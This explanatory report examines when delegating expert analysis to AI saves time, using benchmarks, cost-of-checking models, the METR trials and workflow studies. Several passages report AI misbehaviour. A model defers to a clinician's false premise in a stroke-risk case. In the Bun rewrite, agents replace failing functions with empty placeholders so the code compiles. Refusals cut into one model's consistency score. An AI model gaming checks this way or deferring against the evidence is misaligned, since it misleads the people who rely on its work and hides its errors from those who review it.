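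Some agents accepted a premise that the files contradicted. In one task, an urgent-care clinician asks for help interpreting lab results before sending a patient home on the steroid prednisone. The clinician describes the case as "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually temporary facial paralysis. But the patient's record also lists slightly slurred speech and neck pain after moving heavy furniture, which could mean a torn artery and a risk of stroke. GPT-5.6 Sol noted in its reasoning that the symptoms might have a vascular cause, but then wrote, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and found it reasonable to start the steroid and discharge the patient. A Grok model with the same record recommended emergency evaluation instead.

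In another case, Grok 4.6 was asked about a patient going to surgery to have dead tissue removed from an amputation wound. It collected the facts about the wound and recommended aggressive surgery, but those facts suggested pyoderma gangrenosum, an inflammatory disease that surgery can make worse. The criteria called for postponing the operation until a biopsy or a specialist's evaluation.

Other agents missed a wrong input and based an otherwise consistent analysis on it. In one finance task, the agent had to decide whether anything should stop a new client's fund reports from going out that day. Somebody had entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appeared as $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly recommended delaying the reports because of two smaller pricing problems, with a net effect of $132,000, but it also said that nothing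 else stood in the way of release. A manager who fixed those two problems and sent the reports would have overstated the holding by $25.7 million.

Grok 4.6 made a similar mistake when it advised a furniture retailer to borrow money for a new store. It calculated that the company's debt would be 2.66 times earnings, under the lender's limit of 3. But the forecasts it used had added customer returns to sales at five existing stores instead of subtracting them. With that error corrected, the loan would push the company's debt over the limit.

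Finley and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how often such errors happen. None of them involves the top-scoring model. People make such errors too, and the wrong currency in the fund task began as a human typing error.

Errors like these matter more in analysis than in routine work because later steps depend on earlier ones. If software transcribes a word wrongly in one of the reporter's recorded calls, only one sentence is affected, and she may notice because it makes no sense. But an agent that misreads the currency of the payments to the consultancy will get every total and comparison that uses them wrong, even though the arithmetic is correct and the report reads well. An error can also reverse the conclusion, as with the retailer's loan, rather than just make it less precise.

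A false premise is especially hard to catch because the person who asked usually believes it too. The clinician already thought the patient had Bell's palsy, so an AI that agreed would have seemed to confirm the diagnosis. A reporter who already suspects that a contract was rigged faces the same risk with the leading instructions that Bertran and colleagues tested.

The tax results suggest that judgement is harder for AI than calculation. In Vals AI's test, the top score for numbers and calculations was 87.97%, while no model scored above 74% on deciding which rules and rulings apply. But preparing documents ready to file was just as hard, and that partly involves following a procedure.

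### What a model can do and what it does every time

An expert who has seen an AI solve a problem once still doesn't know whether it will solve the next one like it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four similar ones and asked 18 models each question six times.

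Their measure of consistency is the chance that a model gives 16 right answers out of 16, with four answers drawn at random for each question in a family. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly all six times and the fourth correctly five times out of six. It has given 23 right answers out of 24, which is 96%. The chance that four answers drawn from the six for the last question are all right is

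(5/6) × (4/5) × (3/4) × (2/3) = 1/3

so the model's consistency score for the family is only 33%.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their consistency scores averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, at 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader on DAYJOB, scored 91.2% on a single try and 63.0% for consistency, and about four points of the shortfall came from refusals to answer. People don't normally ask an AI the same question 16 times, but a long analysis involves many small steps, and a model that gets one in 25 wrong will usually make at least one mistake along the way.

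About half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Asking a model the same question again can reveal an answer that changes, but not one that is always wrong. Asking a different model may not help either, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. For one problem with four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version and did well on the other three.

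The test is less informative about work with text, because visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, caused 73% of wrong answers. On text-only questions, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% for consistency. But experts' evidence often includes images, such as the screenshots of the fund's share prices and the reporter's scanned contracts. The questions are also harder for AI than a random selection would be, because the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had failed.

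In about 8% of wrong answers, as in the Bell's palsy case, the model accepted a false premise or gave the well-known solution to a familiar puzzle and overlooked a changed detail. Most wrong answers came without a warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%.

People also make mistakes on these questions. Without calculators or other tools, individuals answered 90.8% correctly, below the best models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure people's consistency, so the test doesn't show whether a person would do better across all 16 answers.

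They did find that people and models have trouble with different things. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people but among the models' weakest skills. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and AI accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. This makes AI's mistakes hard to anticipate. A senior analyst checks a junior's work most closely where she would have struggled herself, so she may check AI's work in the wrong places.

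### Accuracy in news

The main evidence for journalism is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

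The study tested consumer versions of the assistants from the spring of 2025, and every model behind them is now several generations old, so the 45% is not a current error rate. It also tested answers to readers' questions, not investigative work. But bad sourcing is a particular problem for reporters, because even a true statement is of little use to them if they can't trace its source.

### Who builds the tests

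Most of these benchmarks come from organisations with something to gain from the results. OpenAI sells the models it tests on GDPval, and high scores support its case that businesses should use them. Surge AI, which built DAYJOB, trains models for other developers. A post listed on its website describes its work on an NVIDIA model. Mercor is in a similar business, and both companies benefit when tests reveal weaknesses that developers will pay to fix.

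Humanity's First Exam comes mainly from Google DeepMind, which competes with the other companies it tested. The Remote Labor Index is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, and Scale, which sells training data. The broadcasters also have a stake because AI assistants use their reporting and compete with them for audiences.

A company's stake in a result doesn't make the result wrong. Anthropic's model beat OpenAI's in OpenAI's own first GDPval results, and OpenAI's models beat Google's on Humanity's First Exam. More caution is needed when a company's own product wins. *FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft benchmark for finance agents, found that Microsoft's finance agent was more reliable than the general-purpose agents tested.

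DAYJOB's scores may also depend on its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which comes from the same developer as the model in first place. An AI judge might favour work that resembles its own. Surge AI has published all 50 healthcare tasks, 50 of the 80 finance tasks and the grading software, so other researchers can rerun those tasks with a different judge.

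## When does checking the AI's work cancel the time it saves?

Checking cancels the saving when briefing the AI, reviewing its output and redoing what fails take at least as long as the expert would have needed alone. In Anthropic's 2025 interviews with scientists, an information security researcher said that confirming every detail "kind of defeats the purpose" of using an agent, and a mathematician said that verification brought the total back to about the same time. Yet 86% of the 1,000 people interviewed from the general workforce said AI saved them time. Both groups may be right, because whether AI saves time depends on the task.

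### The basic calculation

Suppose an expert would need H hours to do a task alone. Briefing and running the AI takes M hours, and reviewing its output takes R hours. The output is acceptable with probability p. If it isn't, she throws it away and does the task herself. Her expected time is

M + R + (1 − p)H

and delegating saves time when that is less than H, which means when

p > (M + R)/H

Suppose an analysis takes an expert ten hours, M is 0.2 hours (12 minutes), and p is 0.24, about the best strict pass rate on DAYJOB. If the review takes three hours, the expected total is 0.2 + 3 + 0.76 × 10 = 10.8 hours, so the expert would finish sooner working alone. If the review takes one hour and the AI is just as accurate, the total is 8.8 hours, so delegating saves time. To break even, the AI's output would have to be acceptable 32% of the time with the three-hour review and 12% of the time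 with the one-hour review.

Two experts with the same AI and the same task can therefore make opposite decisions, and both be right, if one checks faster. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows this in a more general model, where a tiny difference in someone's ability to check can change the best choice from doing the task by hand to delegating it, with or without a review.

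Asking the AI to try again doesn't necessarily help, because she has to review each attempt. If each attempt is equally likely to succeed and she repeats until one is acceptable, her expected time is (M + R)/p, which is 13.3 hours with the three-hour review and 5 hours with the one-hour review. In practice, the chance of success may improve as she rewrites her instructions, or stay near zero if the AI makes the same mistake every time.

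### Errors that the review misses

The calculation so far assumes that she catches every bad output. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each use AI to draft a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saved more time on the brief, but somebody will have to correct the two wrong figures later.

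To include such errors, let d be the chance that the review catches a bad output, and L the hours that a missed one eventually costs. The expected total becomes

M + R + (1 − p)[dH + (1 − d)L]

The expert might instead have a much better AI, with p = 0.8, and a one-hour review that catches 90% of bad outputs. If dealing with a missed bad output takes 100 hours, the expected total is 5.0 hours, half of what she would need alone. If it takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, the expected total is 13.0 hours, and delegating seems to take longer than working alone. For the reporter with the leaked documents, the 100 hours might go to a published correction and some repair work with sources, and the 500 hours to a libel case.

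That comparison is biased against delegating because it assumes that the expert never makes mistakes. Suppose 1% of her own analyses contain an equally serious error, including those she redoes after rejecting the AI's version. At L = 500, the expected total is then 10 + 0.01 × 500 = 15 hours if she works alone and 13.9 hours if she delegates, so delegating saves 1.1 hours.

| | Working alone | Delegating with a one-hour review |
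|---|---|---|
| Expert's own time | 10.0 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Chance that an error gets through | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Expected total if a miss costs 100 hours | 11.0 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Expected total if a miss costs 500 hours | 15.0 hours | 13.9 hours |
| Expected total if a miss costs 1,000 hours | 20.0 hours | 24.8 hours |

Delegating a task saves seven hours of her time but lets through about 1.2 more errors per hundred tasks. Dividing the hours saved by the added error rate shows that the two options break even when a missed error does about 590 hours' worth of damage. Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost and recommends reporting it so that people can compare it with the damage an error would do in their own work.

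With the same numbers, using the AI's output unchecked takes her 0.2 + 0.2L hours. Skipping the review therefore saves time only if a miss loses her less than about 16 hours, which may be true of a background note but is unlikely for a published finding.

L often falls on somebody else, such as an employer or a client. A worker who counts only her own hours will then check too little. Huang and colleagues show that an employer can end up with worse work even though the AI has made each worker better off.

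### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest omission from this calculation is partly usable output. An expert rarely throws away a whole report because one section is wrong. In the first example, with p = 0.24 and a three-hour review, delegating took 48 minutes longer than doing the work herself because she redid every failed analysis from scratch. If she could repair a failed one in four hours instead of redoing it in ten, the total would drop to 6.2 hours. Delegating would save time as long as repairs took less than about nine hours. Many of the failed attempts in DAYJOB missed only a few criteria, so assuming a full redo is probably too pessimistic for them.

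Other omissions also make delegation look worse than it is. The expert can do something else while the AI runs, and if she has to redo a failed attempt, she already knows the files from reviewing it. The AI may notice something she would have missed. One omission has the opposite effect, because she may reject good work by mistake and redo it needlessly.

She also doesn't know p in advance and can only learn it by checking. Lijo treats a review as a search in which each further minute is a little less likely to turn up an error. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and wastes ten hours if she misses it. Checking is then not worthwhile if fewer than 0.85% of the AI's drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate on a particular kind of task is that low, she would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. A newsroom that transcribes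 calls every day could do that, but an investigative reporter may not do 352 comparable analyses in her career.

Until the AI reaches that level, improving its accuracy mostly saves checking time. An expert who checks sensibly will check a more accurate AI less, so about as many errors get through as before. Making errors easier to find reduces the number that get through.

Overestimating an AI's reliability loses more time than underestimating it. With the same figures, someone who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task, counting the errors she misses, if the AI errs in more than about one draft in twelve. Someone who believes it is ten times less reliable loses seven minutes to unnecessary checking. An expert who is unsure how reliable an AI is therefore has a reason to lean towards checking its work, even if this sometimes wastes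 time.

Lijo tested part of this with an AI model as the reviewer, checking briefs that each contained nine figures. When the instructions gave the error rate as a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Because the reviewer was a single AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, the result supports the reasoning but doesn't show how people behave.

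### Review time in GDPval

In their GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI used the basic formula, with p as the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the AI's work. They estimated that an expert needed 404 minutes for an average task and measured 109 minutes for a review. The AI took only a few minutes. Delegating therefore breaks even when graders prefer the AI's work in about 28% of comparisons.

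| Model | Comparisons won | Speed-up with no review | Speed-up with one attempt, then redo | Speed-up with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A speedup ratio below 1 means the expert would have been faster alone. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said frontier models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. With review and rework included, GPT-5's speed advantage was 12% to 39%. With GPT-4o, trying repeatedly was worse than trying once, because each extra review took more time than it was likely to save.

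Newer models fail less often than these older ones. If reviews still take as long, applying the formula to GPT-5.5's score of 84.9%, which also counts ties, gives a speed-up of about 2.3 times. But as Lijo points out, even a perfect model would make these tasks at most 3.6 times faster if an expert reviewed its work, because the expert would still spend nearly two hours reading.

The estimates could be too high or too low. The formula counts a full redo whenever the human's work was better, even though other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". But it also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which made up roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures. The review time comes from graders who were comparing the AI's work with a person's and seeing the task for the first time. An expert checking work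 on her own project might be faster, or she might be slower if the work will carry her name.

### What happened when developers used AI

The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 real tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

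Checking was part of the reason for the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one "wasted at least an hour" on an AI solution before deleting it and writing the code himself. Three quarters said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% often had to make major changes. In a sample of screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and additional time writing instructions and waiting. Because that 9% doesn't explain the whole slowdown, Becker and colleagues also point to overoptimism, the size of the projects and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked.

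The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and there was moderate evidence that AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. This may be because an expert in her own specialty has a small H in the formula, so even a short review uses up much of the possible saving. The same AI may help her a lot in an unfamiliar field, although she is less likely to spot its mistakes there.

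The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Lijo reanalysed the data and got 19% or 24% depending on how he averaged the tasks. Because each task was done only once, with or without AI, the data can't show how often AI helped. The share of tasks on which it saved time could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits. The uncertainty ranges for the change in time, −38% to +9% and −15% to +9% respectively, both include zero.

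METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the real speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

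The early-2025 slowdown is therefore no guide to today's tools, but it is still a warning that those developers misjudged their own work by about 40 percentage points. A scientist who says checking takes as long as doing the analysis, or a manager who says AI has halved the time, could be just as wrong if they haven't timed the work.

### Why interpretation is expensive to check

Suppose the reporter's AI concludes that the construction company bribed officials through the consultancy. She can check the payments it cites in minutes by opening the bank statements. It takes her much longer to find out whether such payments are unusual, or whether a document the AI didn't cite contains an innocent explanation. To rule that out, she has to go through the remaining files, which is most of the work she hoped to avoid.

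In the formula, R then approaches H. If reviewing a ten-hour analysis takes eight hours, delegating saves time only if the AI is right more than 82% of the time. If the review takes ten hours, delegating saves no time, however accurate the AI is.

She could save time by checking only the cited pages, but she would miss more errors. In the example where missing a bad output loses 500 hours, delegating would take an expected 13.9 hours with a one-hour review that caught 90% of bad outputs. If the same review caught only half, delegating would take an expected 52.7 hours. The mistakes a quick review misses also tend to be the serious ones. For example, recalculating the totals in the DAYJOB fund reports would not have exposed the share price in the wrong currency.

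Interpretation also has no answer key. Even GDPval's expert graders often disagreed about which piece of work was better. If the reporter redoes the analysis and reaches a different conclusion, she may have found the AI's mistake, made one of her own, or arrived at another defensible reading of the same files. To find out which, she has to trace both analyses back to the choice where they diverged. Huang and colleagues assume for similar reasons that checking takes more work the deeper it goes, since the first checks catch obvious errors and later ones require recalculating the result, finding outside sources or consulting a specialist.

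A second AI can do some of the checking, such as comparing each claim with its source, far faster than a person can. However, *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI in research, concludes that AI reviewers tend to be too lenient and are weak at judging whether an idea is new. Kelly and colleagues found that different models often fail on the same questions, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than a second person's would be.

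### Proofs and code that a computer can check

Experts have delegated the most to AI where a computer can do most of the checking. In mathematics, a long proof used to take about as much work to check as any analysis. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to fix, and the final version was 129 pages long.

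In 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of that proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every logical step. According to Anthropic, they took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code containing 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody had to read those lines to know the proof was correct, because Lean checked the logic and another program confirmed that the theorem matched its standard statement. According to Anthropic's technical report, people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

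With a check like this, R is close to zero however long the proof is, and d is close to 1. The AI can fail most of the time and still be worth using. If each attempt took a person one minute and succeeded 1% of the time, she would need 100 minutes on average to get a proof. A 1% success rate would be useless for the reporter's analysis.

Even a computer's check needs some care. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a nonsensical proof of the same theorem. The bug was outside Lean's kernel, the core that verifies proofs, and anyone who listed the proof's assumptions would have seen an extra one. Lean's developers fixed it within five days. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard assumptions, so this bug doesn't affect it.

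The check also shows only whether the theorem follows, not whether it was worth proving or what anyone learns from it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, praised the achievement but said it tells us nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Software tests work in a similar way, though they prove less. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, had about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 Claude agents at a time translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates three engineers would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the result, but the code is public and in use.

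The translation added about a million lines, too many for one person to review properly, so Sumner relied on Bun's existing tests. These make more than a million checks and work whatever language Bun is written in. At least two other agents looked for reasons why each agent's code was wrong. Sumner also read much of the code himself and watched the agents for most of the 11 days. At one stage he asked them to get the code to compile, and they replaced the functions that had errors with empty placeholders. This let the code compile without fixing the errors, so he had to change the instructions.

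By the end every test passed, and Sumner had confirmed that none had been skipped or deleted. The new version still introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. In one, a necessary step ran in the build developers use for debugging but was missing from the build users receive.

Code isn't always this quick to check. The developers in METR's first trial also had tests, but their projects had demanding standards for style and documentation, and some requirements were known only to the maintainers. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents could often get the main function of a task right but still fall short of those standards. Even when code passed its tests, someone had to read it to decide whether the project should accept it.

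Bun's developers also spent years building its tests, and the old program already defined what the new one should do, so most of the work of checking was done before the first agent started. That effort was worthwhile because the tests run every time anyone changes the code. The reporter will ask only once whether this company bribed these officials, and she would already have to know the answer to write a test for it.

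## Why do AI tools fit badly into the way experts work?

An AI's answer can be correct and quick to check but of little use to an expert because it comes at the wrong point in her work, is in a form she can't use, or lacks information only she has. Workflow compatibility is how well a tool fits the order, materials and habits of a person's work.

The term draws on two older ideas. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers argued that people adopt something new more readily when they see it as consistent with their values, experience and needs. In 1995 the information systems researchers Dale Goodhue and Ronald Thompson proposed the idea of task-technology fit, arguing that a technology improves people's performance only if they use it and it suits their tasks.

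Rogers's idea is about how a tool seems to people, while Goodhue and Thompson's is about how well people work with it. The two can differ, as in METR's first trial, where developers thought AI was speeding them up while it slowed them down. Experts' complaints about fit therefore help explain why they hesitate to delegate, but don't prove that a tool would make their work worse.

### Going back and forth between evidence and interpretation

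Intelligence analysts, who assess reports and images for governments and armed forces, usually start interpreting evidence before they finish collecting it. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes their work as two connected loops, using a model Pirolli developed with Stuart Card. In the foraging loop, the analyst looks for information, filters it, reads it and extracts what seems useful. In the sensemaking loop, she builds an explanation and revises it to fit the evidence as well as possible. She moves between the loops many times, because new material can suggest a theory, which may lead her back to material she passed over.

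The reporter with the 5,000 leaked documents had no reason to care about an email on an office lease until she noticed the payments to the consultancy. After that, the lease might show that the consultancy shares a building with an official's relative, or that it has real staff and does real work. A tool that takes one request, searches the files and writes a finished report has to select documents before she has the theory that makes the lease relevant. She can ask again, but she won't learn from the report that the lease exists.

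Pirolli calls the model "notional", and the study published with it rests on interviews with only ten analysts, who described past assignments from memory. But qualitative researchers, who study interviews and other texts, also care about when a tool is used. An earlier study had found them generally opposed to using AI in analysis. Feuston and Brubaker (2021) interviewed 15 qualitative researchers for *Putting Tools in Their Place* and found that their willingness to use AI depended on the stage of the work. They were willing to use it to explore data and to help with coding (labelling passages by theme), as long as it assisted their analysis and didn't automate it.

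Researchers often change the themes as they read, so coding is less routine than it looks. If an AI labels every passage for them, they skip the reading that would have led them to better labels. These interviews predate today's chatbots, so they are better evidence of what researchers want from a tool than of what current tools can do.

Matching an analyst's usual order of work isn't always desirable, because people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Pirolli's project tested software for the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method designed to interrupt this habit. The analyst makes a table of possible explanations and evidence, notes which evidence counts for or against each explanation, and tries to rule explanations out. In an earlier paper-based test of the method, everyone showed some bias, but people who used the method distorted the evidence less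 than those who didn't. The benefit was smaller for experts than for non-experts.

A later version let analysts share their tables. Groups with mixed opinions were less biased than groups whose members all leaned the same way, but no less biased than people working alone. Pirolli and his colleagues suspected that the effort of collaborating through the software cancelled out the benefit. A tool that challenges people's habits can therefore help, but it has to be easy to use.

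### How much of the writing and sorting AI should do

Many AI tools offer either a list of search results or a complete draft, and some researchers want something in between. For *Probing the Future of Meta-Analysis*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a writing program for people who review large numbers of studies. A researcher marks a claim in her draft, and AI agents search papers she has chosen. They sort the evidence into supporting, sceptical and contradicting. Eight researchers, aged 23 to 31 and mostly in computing, used the program on their own writing for a week and checked 105 claims. They then discussed the program in two workshops of four.

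The experts firmly rejected AI as an author or co-author because they felt it would take away their control and narrow their thinking. Yet most accepted 70–80% accuracy when the AI sorted papers into categories, because they saw the categories as low-effort experiments that could stimulate their own ideas and then be thrown away. A missed error does little harm if nobody plans to keep the result, but in a published review, the same accuracy would put at least one paper in five in the wrong category.

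Participants disagreed most sharply over the sentences that connect one cited paper to another. One wanted the AI to write them, to save time. Another was happy to drag papers into the text as citations but said, "I must write the verbs myself." Her objection makes sense because the choice of verb is often a judgement about the evidence, such as whether a new study "confirms", "qualifies" or "contradicts" an older one. A tool that only produces whole paragraphs makes that judgement for her as well as doing the formatting.

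Participants also disagreed about where the evidence should appear. Some wanted it beside the draft so that they could check claims as they wrote, and others wanted a separate screen where they could check everything at once. They also disagreed about whether text, images or a network diagram would show it best. No single layout would have suited all eight, even though they came from similar fields.

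They were more united in disliking having to switch between programs for writing, storing papers and checking claims. One group wanted the AI to treat their notes as the most reliable guide to what mattered. "If I highlighted it in Zotero, the AI should know it's important," said one participant, referring to a program for managing references. That would save effort, but highlights record only what a person has already noticed. The reporter has probably highlighted the payments and not the office lease, so an AI that relied on her highlights would likely find more support for her suspicion.

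Eight participants are enough to show that such disagreements exist, but too few to show how common each view is. Cheng and colleagues also ran the workshops themselves, after participants had spent a week using a tool built on the idea that AI should check claims and people should do the writing. Other scientists seem more willing to use AI for writing, which was one of the main uses OpenAI found when it analyzed scientists' ChatGPT messages.

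### Answers without reasons at the moment of decision

An expert who disagrees with a colleague can ask why, but radiologists at a large US teaching hospital couldn't do that with the AI tools they used day to day. Starting in January 2019, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists work in three departments and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022).

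The radiologists formed an opinion on each case before looking at the AI's result. All three tools used neural networks, had performed well in published tests and provided no explanations for their results. In most of the cases observed in each department, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's opinion, which made her less certain. But only the lung specialists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements.

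| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scans in thin slices, with adjustable contrast, and earlier scans | Eight mammogram images, earlier mammograms and sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images |
| Uncertainty before seeing the AI's result | High | High | Lower |
| Workload | High, with pressure to work fast | More than 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight bone-age cases a day, among 40–50 other diagnoses |
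| AI's result | Circles around possible nodules | Shapes around suspicious areas | An age in years and months |
| Usual response | Investigated the marked areas and regularly changed the diagnosis | Looked briefly and dismissed the result | Looked at the same images again and rarely changed the diagnosis |

When the AI marked a spot on a lung scan, radiologists could zoom in, scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare older scans. One radiologist who had missed three marked spots investigated each, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. He didn't need to know why the AI had marked them, because he could check for himself whether they were nodules. Lebovitz and colleagues call this kind of checking "AI interrogation practices".

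The bone-age specialists had little to investigate. Their textbook showed one standard image for each year of age, but the AI gave results such as 11 years and 8 months. "How does it get that?" asked one radiologist, who couldn't have defended such a precise figure. The diagnosis depends on whether a child's bone age falls within a normal range, which a difference of a few months may not change. The disagreement may therefore often have mattered less than it seemed, and the AI's extra precision caused doubt without necessarily helping the radiologists.

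In breast imaging, radiologists had more evidence but very little time, and they complained that the AI marked many harmless spots. One said it was "just another step for me to do". The tool added work even to simple cases because it gave an opinion on every patient, whereas radiologists normally consult a colleague only when they are unusually unsure.

The three departments differed in their evidence, workload, task and AI tool, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. Lebovitz and colleagues also lacked the long-term records needed to tell whether patients did better when radiologists used the AI's results. It's therefore unclear whether the breast specialists sensibly ignored a poor tool or missed chances to spare patients further tests.

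Explanations would probably help. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should let practitioners understand how it reaches a recommendation, so they can decide whether to change their own judgement. The bone-age tool already had a feature for mapping the parts of the X-ray that most influenced its result, but the hospital hadn't installed it. However, explanations take time to read, and a radiologist with under three minutes for each patient may not read them.

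Radiology AI has improved since 2019 and, according to Knowable Magazine, now matches or exceeds physicians' performance. The physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar say it still fits badly into doctors' work. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar describes the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence". Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* summarises their proposal to give AI and doctors separate steps or separate cases. One option is for AI to handle routine cases alone. This would end the second opinions that slowed down the breast specialists, but no radiologist would check the routine cases.

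### Knowledge that never reaches the tool

The lung specialists and the AI looked at the same scan, but in much expert work the person knows things that the AI has no access to. For *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, Cifliku and Heuer (2026) interviewed 21 local journalists, with an average of 19 years' experience, in western Germany between June and August 2025. Many said AI couldn't understand local context, and several pointed out that much of what they report comes from conversations and isn't online.

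One journalist imagined a suburb with many migrants where a far-right party wins most of the votes. An AI could find the pattern in the election results, but it couldn't explain why people had voted for a party that might harm them. A reporter would have to interview experts to find out. Another journalist warned that a number can look concrete without having one definite meaning, so a reporter has to know what an official statistic counts.

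*Iceberg Sensemaking* (Berret and Munzner, 2022) explains this problem in general terms by comparing data to the visible tip of an iceberg. Below it are schemas, the ideas and assumptions that give data its meaning. Some are explicit, such as a written definition of a "road accident", and an AI can read them. Others are tacit, meaning that people rely on them without having written them down. A crime reporter may know that one police station logs every complaint and another only the serious ones, but not think to mention it until someone compares the two.

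Some knowledge is easy to write down but unsafe to share with an AI. The journalists emphasised their relationships with human sources, who may share sensitive information only with someone they trust. Most also said that their IT departments banned unapproved external tools. A journalist who wants an AI to consider everything she knows may therefore have to leave out the most important information.

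Besides the tools and the rules, the journalists' own skills and assumptions were obstacles. Many lacked confidence with data, and some struggled with Excel. Some assumed that if Google couldn't find information, AI couldn't either, but an AI that can read a newsroom's own archive could find things Google can't. Cifliku and Heuer conclude that the journalists had limited awareness of what AI could do. The study can't show how well AI would have fitted their work in practice, because the journalists only watched videos of two prototypes.

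### Whether AI adds chores

AI tools can also fit badly because they create small tasks around the main job. Several of the German journalists said checking AI output doubled their work, and one complained that new tools only added to an already overwhelming number of applications. Survey data from UK journalists may support this. *Gulf between AI journalism hype and concerns at the coalface revealed* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that 59% of those who used AI every day said they spent too much time on low-level tasks, compared with 37% of those who didn't use it at all.

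These figures come from the Reuters Institute's 2024 survey. Neil Thurman, one of its authors, told Ponsford that AI may be "adding chores, as well as removing them". Journalists who use it have to clean data, write instructions and check the results.

But the survey questioned each journalist only once, so it can't show that AI caused the difference. The Reuters Institute points out that journalists with many chores may turn to AI to get through them. If 75% of the daily users had complained about low-level work before they started using AI, a fall to 59% would mean that AI had helped, even though they still complained more than non-users. Working in several formats, such as text, video and graphics, could also both create chores and encourage journalists to use AI. Among those who worked in five or more formats, 62% used AI at least monthly, compared with 48% of those who worked in one.

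The survey counts against the claim that AI had already freed its heaviest users for better work. More frequent users were no happier with the time they spent on complex and creative tasks, and the most satisfied journalists were those who never used AI. To measure AI's effect, researchers would have to follow the same journalists before and after they adopt it, or randomly assign who gets it.

### Whether agents in the expert's own files would fit better

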